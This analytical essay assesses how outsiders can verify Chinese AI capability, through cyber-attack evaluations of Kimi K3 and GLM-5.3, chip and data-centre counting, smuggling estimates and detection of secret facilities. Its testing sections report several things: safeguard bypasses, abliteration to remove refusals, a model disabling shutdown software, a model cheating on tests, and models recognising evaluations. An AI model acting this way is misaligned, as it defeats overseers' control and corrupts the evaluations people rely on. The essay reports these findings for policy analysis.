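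One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and it has to build the most powerful attack it can. Crashing the program earns some credit. The most severe attack is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20.

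Kimi K3 partly completed many tasks. It scored 32 per cent overall, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. An observer who looked only at complete attacks would have missed this improvement from one Chinese model to the next. However, GLM-5.2 scored about 21 per cent on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report, so a difference of a few points between reports may not mean much.

In the other test, the model had to attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5.

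Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview first did so. This is the most worrying result, and averages don't show it. The most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. Because Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

Real companies' networks would be harder to break into than this one, which was built with a way in and has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting the attacks when the testers asked it to.

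### GLM-5.3 narrows the gap

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outside testers broadly confirmed the company's warning about the model's capability.

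CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which makes Mythos. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on.

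Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it competes with Z.ai and had cited the danger of such models to justify limiting the release of Mythos. The comparison of safeguards may also favour Claude, because Anthropic has had the opportunity to defend its own models against simple attacks that its staff know about. The finding about capability is easier to trust, since it agrees with CAISI's assessment and Z.ai's own warning.

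In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity. Its foreword relies on the same assessments by CAISI and an American developer, so it is not independent confirmation. A week later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Both could be right, since China could be close behind in hacking but further behind overall, or could lose ground later.

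### Objections to the tests

DeepSeek cannot inspect PortBench, so it has to take CAISI's word that the tasks are fair and the marking is correct. This is a drawback of keeping the tasks private, but publishing them would let every developer train on them. ExploitBench also supports the conclusion, and because it is public, Z.ai or a Chinese government institute can run it on the same weights that CAISI used.

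Even if two states agreed on a test, they would still have to agree on how to run it. On the model page *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says it ran the model in Claude Code, an agent program made by Anthropic, and pooled the model's results across three revisions of each task. Pooling can raise a score considerably. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of success on each of three independent tries, it has a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A pooled score is legitimate, but it measures something different from a score for one try.

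CAISI also has a national interest in the outcome. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official duties include assessing adversaries' systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

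Which way this interest would bias the results is unclear. A commerce secretary who wants to sell American AI would like Chinese models to look weak, while a congressional committee that wants restrictions would like them to look dangerous. CAISI has also published findings that give little support to either argument. It reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which doesn't fit a simple account of Chinese AI as unsafe.

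Some rankings suggest that Chinese models are not several months behind American ones. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent.

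Stanford's percentage comes from a leaderboard where people see two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, about 40 more than ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 40-point lead means that voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Expressing the lead as a percentage of 1,503 makes little sense because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without any change in the models themselves.

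The near-parity may still be real for ordinary questions, where voters see little difference between two good answers. Other rankings measure particular skills. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) notes that, within a day of its release, Kimi K3 took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building web interfaces. In the assessment that came a week later, it completed none of the 41 browser attacks. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that GLM-5.3 came second to Fable 5 on an independent ranking for difficult software projects. Those rankings are good evidence of programming skill, but they reveal little about catastrophic capability.

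A government can also withhold its test results. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the findings stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to decide what to do. The delay prevented allies and the public, though not Washington, from using the results. Outsiders should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from a lack of published results, or from published results that political appointees have helped to select.

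The same official calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic" and suggests regular joint assessments with allies, which Beijing would find harder to dismiss as protectionism. The official estimates that $60 million a year, six times the center's current budget, could pay for a robust operation there. In early December 2026, GLM-5.3 was still the latest Chinese model with an assessment on NIST's list of publications.

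### Chinese and neutral testers

Tests by countries and companies outside the rivalry would carry more weight with both sides. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The institute found the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan is an American ally, so Beijing may not regard it as neutral, but the institute does not answer to the US Commerce Department.

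Irregular, a private AI security firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models. American, Japanese and private testers thus agree that GLM-5.3 is a large step up for open-weight models.

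Chinese organisations test Chinese models too. The most regular tests come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that started its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) explains that CAICT works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. The 2026 programme includes an assessment of how autonomously AI can write code. Working with the alliance may give CAICT better access than a foreign tester would have, but it also gives CAICT a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

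Fangcun AI, an independent group in Beijing, found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software, which shows that an independent Chinese tester can publish unflattering results. It examined how a model behaves when it has a chance to resist control, which CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 hardly cover. An American analyst interested in loss of control would learn more from Fangcun's work than from another estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

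### What the tests leave out

A test result can mislead even when the tester is honest and has the right weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that GLM-5.3 broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers in tests by Irregular. If nobody notices the cheating, the model's score will be too high. To prevent cheating in some of its own tests, Z.ai limited the websites that GLM-5.3 could reach.

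Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as Fangcun suspected of V4.1 Flash. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that this awareness had risen in Chinese models from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Item response theory does not correct for this, because it treats every success and failure as genuine.

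Outsiders cannot download a model that its developer has not released, so they would need the developer's consent to test it. The results for GLM-5.3 show the minimum that Z.ai could build by August 2026, but they do not show what unreleased models the company or the Chinese armed forces had.

Testing downloaded weights also reveals little about the safeguards on a developer's own service. Z.ai could add filters to the GLM-5.2 service it sells online to block dangerous requests or harmful answers. CAISI did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services, and it cautions that tests of those services might give different results, especially on safeguards. If Z.ai claimed that its online service refused to help with attacks, nobody could confirm or refute the claim from CAISI's report. A tester could sign up as a customer, as Fangcun did with DeepSeek, but could then no longer be certain which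 model was answering.

Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models altogether. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Another is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. The House committee estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

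CAISI did not test models with their safeguards removed. It describes its safeguards results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone can misuse the model by typing requests. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies or add a filter to them. Foreign governments therefore have to plan for what an open-weight model can do when it refuses nothing, however well the original did on safeguards tests.

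## Counting a state's AI chips and data centres

A foreign government can estimate how many chips a developer has for training models, even if it cannot download the developer's private models. The estimate sets an upper limit on what a programme could be building. If China or the United States said that nobody in the country was training a model above a certain size, the other government would first want to know how many such training runs the country's chips could support.

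Analysts can count a state's AI chips by tracing them from the factory to their owners, through sales, imports, smuggling and rental. They can also estimate how many chips each data centre holds from satellite images, permits and power equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes its data and methods, does both. Many other public estimates are based on its numbers, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

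### Following chips from factory to owner

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that sits beside them. Chip companies seldom publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates them in *AI Chip Sales*, starting from the companies' reported revenue and approximate prices. Most of these estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

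The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Nvidia, the largest seller, said that slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026 came from its five largest cloud customers. Epoch AI divides that share among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to named companies. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures must be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because China bought about 1.5 million of just one Nvidia model, the H20. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, using customs records, that 72 per cent of the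 AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use. An analyst in Beijing can therefore estimate the American total well from company accounts, but can estimate any single laboratory's share much less well.

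### Reading a building from above

Epoch AI finds sites through news, company announcements, social media posts and existing databases. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff looked through satellite images for freshly cleared land. They recognised the site because its new buildings resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

Analysts have to distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories. An AI data centre usually has large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less of ground are sharp enough to count the fans on each cooling unit. Designs vary between countries, and Chinese substations are often indoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*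 adds that operators usually keep water-cooled chillers indoors, where satellites cannot image them.

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment reveals roughly how much power they use. Epoch estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, then calculates

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead.

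IT power is the power available to the computers and their network. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A calculation from the water flow listed in a permit gave about 212 MW.

The last step is to infer the type and number of chips. If Epoch doesn't know which chip model a site uses, it looks at what the owner was buying shortly before the site opened. It then divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the power used by the server and network.

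The cooling estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because operators can run the same equipment in different ways. Epoch expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, but this was a weak test because it had tuned the model on the same cases.

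Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious external fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Other documents help to catch such errors. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and these permits list the number and power of the generators. Epoch had six sources for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. Online permit records are much less complete outside the United States, so a Chinese analyst studying Texas has more evidence than an American studying Inner Mongolia.

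Coverage has grown quickly. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) mapped 13 American sites holding about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, a share it rounded to 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the same percentage to the later total of 20.2 million, but 2.5 million would be only 12 per cent of that total.

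By late November 2026 the database had 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. On 3 December Epoch estimated that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are American. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data on computing clusters and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

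### From megawatts to a training run

Suppose the servers at a site draw about 130 MW. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, or about 1,275 watts including its share of the rest of the server, so the site holds roughly 100,000 H100s. Networking and other computing equipment bring the IT power to about 147 MW, and cooling brings the whole site to between 175 and 205 MW. Journalists often report one figure without specifying whether it covers the servers, all the IT equipment or the whole site. An analyst who mistook a reported site power of 200 MW for server power would count more than 150,000 chips, about 50% more than the site has.

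An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If the developer achieves 40 per cent of that rate for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the cooling estimate is off by a factor of two, the site has between 50,000 and 200,000 chips and the total is between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 6.2 × 10²⁶. If it is off by a factor of 1.4, which is more typical of Epoch's estimates, the total is between 2.2 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶.

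Estimates of training compute depend just as much on other assumptions, including how long a run lasts and which number format it uses. Satellite images don't show a run's length, and Epoch believes that most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes almost twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

The type of chip also matters, especially in China. Huawei, the country's main AI chip designer, has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first AI building opened in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch took parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, and coloured smears where turning fans appeared in the images as signs that buildings were running. By August 2026 it estimated that the site had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

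Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, gets nearly 1,200 from newer Nvidia chips. Horinger therefore has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power but only about 7 per cent of its computing capacity. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) attribute this difference to American limits on chip sales. An observer who compared only the two sites' power would overestimate Horinger's relative computing capacity by a factor of more than two. The estimate for Horinger also assumes that about 76 per cent of its racks hold equipment, a rate reported for the surrounding development zone, because satellite images cannot show whether a rack is empty.

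### How much computing China has

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies get their computing power in several ways. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the computing power from each in April 2026.

| Source of computing | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Early sales of Nvidia's A100 |
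| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Smuggling nobody detected |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Which foreign data centres serve Chinese customers |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from the computing needed to train and run Chinese models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their results until both had finished. Their agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within a factor of ten.

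Estimates differ partly because they count different things. Epoch's estimate of 1.12 million covers official purchases and Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk also counts chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggled chips and rented chips. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of the roughly 20 million in the world. That share is close to the 10 per cent that Epoch found in customs data.

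Estimates of China's AI chips can also be compared with Chinese reports of domestic capacity. According to Trivium China (2026), Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second) of AI computing in May, about 17 per cent of the national total. That implies about 1,600 exaflops nationally, equivalent to 1.6 million H100s if the count uses 16-bit numbers, which is near ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. If the count uses 8-bit numbers, the equivalent is about 800,000 H100s.

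#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher estimate for smuggling: 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two calculations, one of which starts from indictments and press investigations. These describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, half of them from one alleged scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch deducts an allowance for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected cases. It guesses that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, and the choice of figure within that range can change the result eightfold.

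The other calculation multiplies the number of black-market dealers inside China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anything from about 200 to 12,000. The case-based method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the dealer-based method about 700,000.

Epoch and ChinaTalk are closer on the number of physical chips (466,000 and 378,000, respectively) than on their total computing power, because Epoch assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Both estimates build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so neither independently confirms the other. They can also change substantially with new evidence. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case.

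Trade statistics can indicate smuggling even when no smugglers are caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Searching for individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total.

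#### Computing rented abroad

Chips rented abroad never enter China, so neither customs records nor images of Chinese data centres will include them. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays would be a problem for a developer that split a run between chips in Malaysia and chips in China, but a developer can avoid them by carrying its data to Malaysia and doing the whole run there.

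Washington could find out more about China's use of foreign data centres than Beijing could about America's. American companies operated 48 per cent, by value, of the 775 data-centre projects outside the United States examined in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), and American law can compel those companies to hand over records. So far outsiders know little. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing serves Chinese firms, none would say.

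ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China has remote access to about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may already be too high, because Washington and the American laboratories acted against overseas chip rental as well as smuggling in November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

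#### Chips made in China

Chinese AI chip production is growing so fast that any estimate goes out of date within months. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, nearly as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's April total. Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 23 million H100-equivalents.

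Epoch based the Huawei figure on memory, the part in shortest supply. It estimated how much memory Huawei could get from Chinese factories, stockpiles and smuggling, and how many chips that would equip. The result agreed with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. But the figure uses the chips' rated performance, and they probably do less in practice than the conversion suggests because Huawei's software is less mature.

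### Checking where exported chips are

The United States could reduce some of this uncertainty by checking that the chips it allows to be exported stay where they are meant to be. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten methods that could be in use within about a year. Checking shipping documents is cheap, but they rate its effectiveness low because smugglers can forge the documents. They rate visits to data centres as highly effective, though costly and intrusive.

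Visits can also fail to reveal that servers are missing. US prosecutors allege that the men in the Supermicro case filled a site with non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want companies to submit their representatives' names and credentials before a visit. On arrival, inspectors would check the people they meet against that list, look for tampered labels, and test that the equipment works.

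A newer method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Malaysia to Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away, would need at least about 27 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. The owner can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, and the chip signs its reply so that another machine can't respond in its place. The method is cheap and works almost continuously once a chip is installed, but it provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

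Exporters could also ask a customer to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice. If the customer has secretly sold a tenth of its stock, a request for 20 chips has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining methods, with the timing check running continuously and an inspection when something looks wrong.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, so one proposal would have exporters and private auditors do much of the work. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

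These methods would cover chips that the United States exports from now on. They would not find chips already smuggled into China or count Huawei's. Beijing also has no comparable leverage over American laboratories, which do not depend on Chinese chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same tools could later help monitor an international agreement. Both sides would then also need a way to check what the chips compute.

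### Computing capacity and capability

In August 2024 the world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that size two years later. A larger site in the same region, described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, has about 123,000, which would have been a record in September 2024. China's largest visible data centres are therefore about two years behind the world's largest, but the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were only four to eight months behind in American and British government tests.

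Overseas rental may explain part of the difference, and a developer can link several sites for one training run. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the answers of stronger American ones. This practice, called distillation, lets a company benefit from the computing that went into another model without owning the chips. Nobody outside the companies can say how much it has helped. If the November 2026 measures against smuggling, rental and distillation succeed, counts of chips inside China should become a better guide to what its developers can do.

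Better algorithms weaken the link further. Suppose they halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A site that could perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days could, a year later, use the same 90 days to produce a model that once needed 6 × 10²⁶, with no new chips for a satellite to detect. That doubling would matter as much as the largest error in Epoch's cooling model.

Developers also divide their chips between training new models and serving users. Google's chips run its search and advertising systems, train its Gemini models and serve outside customers, and Epoch AI could not determine in *AI Chip Owners* which of these uses is largest. A company that uses a quarter of its 100,000 H100s for training over 90 days gets about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 3 × 10²⁶ if it used them all. It could switch the rest to training later, so a verifier worried about the worst case has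 to assume the higher figure.

Chips that are poor for training may still run finished models well, which is what an attacker with thousands of AI agents would need. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but running a model also depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6.

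The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits, does arithmetic slowly but has fast memory. China's 1.5 million H20s therefore count as 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably better than an H100 for serving users. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's legal imports from 460,000 to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

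## Searching for undeclared facilities and secret projects

A count of chips and data centres includes only those that someone has sold, reported or photographed. A government planning to break an AI agreement would try to hide the forbidden work from that count. One per cent of China's computing capacity is about 20,000 H100-equivalents, while one per cent of America's is about 145,000. China could therefore estimate American capacity with a smaller percentage error than America's estimate of Chinese capacity and still miss a larger secret project.

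A secret project needs a building with power and cooling, and people who know how to train models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways to look for these without the other state's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies can also use spies and intercepted communications.

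### How small a site searchers can find

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what outsiders could see of facilities of different sizes, assuming that nobody was trying to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Usual cooling | Buildings that look similar | Training run in 90 days at 40 per cent of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
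| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |

The servers for 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside one this small would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100s is less conspicuous because it needs only the kind of chiller that many hospitals have, and a site with 100 fits inside a shipping container.

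Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They relied on a small 2025 study by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centres. It identified every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that the program can't find small sites. At the 95 per cent confidence level, its success rate on them could still be as high as 53 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they had only this one analysis and intelligence agencies may do better.

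Searching a whole country is also harder than classifying a set of buildings. If a program scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in 200, analysts would have 5,000 false leads to check. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so imaging all of China once would cost at least $140 million. Governments have their own satellites, but they also need some idea of where to point them.

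Satellite images are more useful once analysts have a location. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken earlier that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished.

Epoch AI, which finds most of its sites through news and company documents, puts the practical limit much higher. 404 Media reported that Epoch told readers of its database that some sites below 100 MW are so obscure that no news, rumour or existing list mentions them, and that together they could hold significant computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit is for recognising a site in an image, whereas Epoch is concerned that nobody will think to look at the site.

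The same limit in megawatts also allows more computing as chips improve. At the efficiency of SpaceX's Colossus 2, 10 MW of computers would amount to about 12,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 4,800 at the efficiency of the Huawei equipment at Horinger. A secret Chinese site would therefore be easier to find if it used Huawei's chips rather than the newest Nvidia ones, because it would need more power for the same amount of computing.

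Whether a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is good enough depends on the agreement. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁷ in about eight years. Satellites could therefore help a lot in enforcing the loosest proposal but would be nearly useless for the strictest. Negotiators would also have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

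### Power records

Electricity use can reveal a data centre in a building that looks ordinary from above. A data centre usually draws power steadily day and night, whereas demand in a shop or office falls when people go home.

But other businesses use power steadily too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, though the estimate probably leaves out many in China. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of about 75 MW. At 1 MW, the candidates include large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses.

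A foreign government also has to obtain the electricity records, and the power company is unlikely to help. Wasil and colleagues expect the government to depend on espionage unless an agreement allows meters. As a precedent, they mention economists who compared China's energy use with its official growth figures and suspected the Chinese government of exaggerating growth.

Power records are most useful when combined with satellites. If satellites have a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular site and power records have a 50 per cent chance, using both raises the chance to 80 per cent, provided the two methods fail independently.

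### Deliberate concealment

A state that expects a search will try to remove or disguise what searchers look for, and it may defeat several methods at once. The combined chance of 80 per cent would then be too high. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They have little evidence for this range, because the classifier study did not test concealment and governments don't publish what their agencies can find.

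Concealment takes more money, special equipment and extra staff, and each of these can leave traces elsewhere. A state that hides a building from satellites still has to buy chips for it. Epoch AI could not assign some chips to any owner. Koopmanschap and Barten infer from these that on the order of a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That would be a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is ten times the size that they consider difficult to hide.

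Ground sensors can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, even at an underground site. Someone has to place them nearby, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a whole country.

### Money, messages and insiders

Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, just as they already report suspicious transactions to financial intelligence units. Ten thousand H100s, for example, would cost roughly $300 million. They describe a case from the early 2010s in which a suspicious transaction report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Such monitoring would work best against a company that has to pay foreign suppliers. A government that buys Chinese chips with Chinese money, or American chips with American money, does not need to use a bank that its rival can watch.

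Intercepting a data centre's internet traffic is of limited use, because the enormous amounts of data that chips exchange during training stay on the site's internal network. Downloads of data and software are small and irregular by comparison. Signals intelligence is more likely to pick up people organising a project, such as an official asking a company to lend its engineers.

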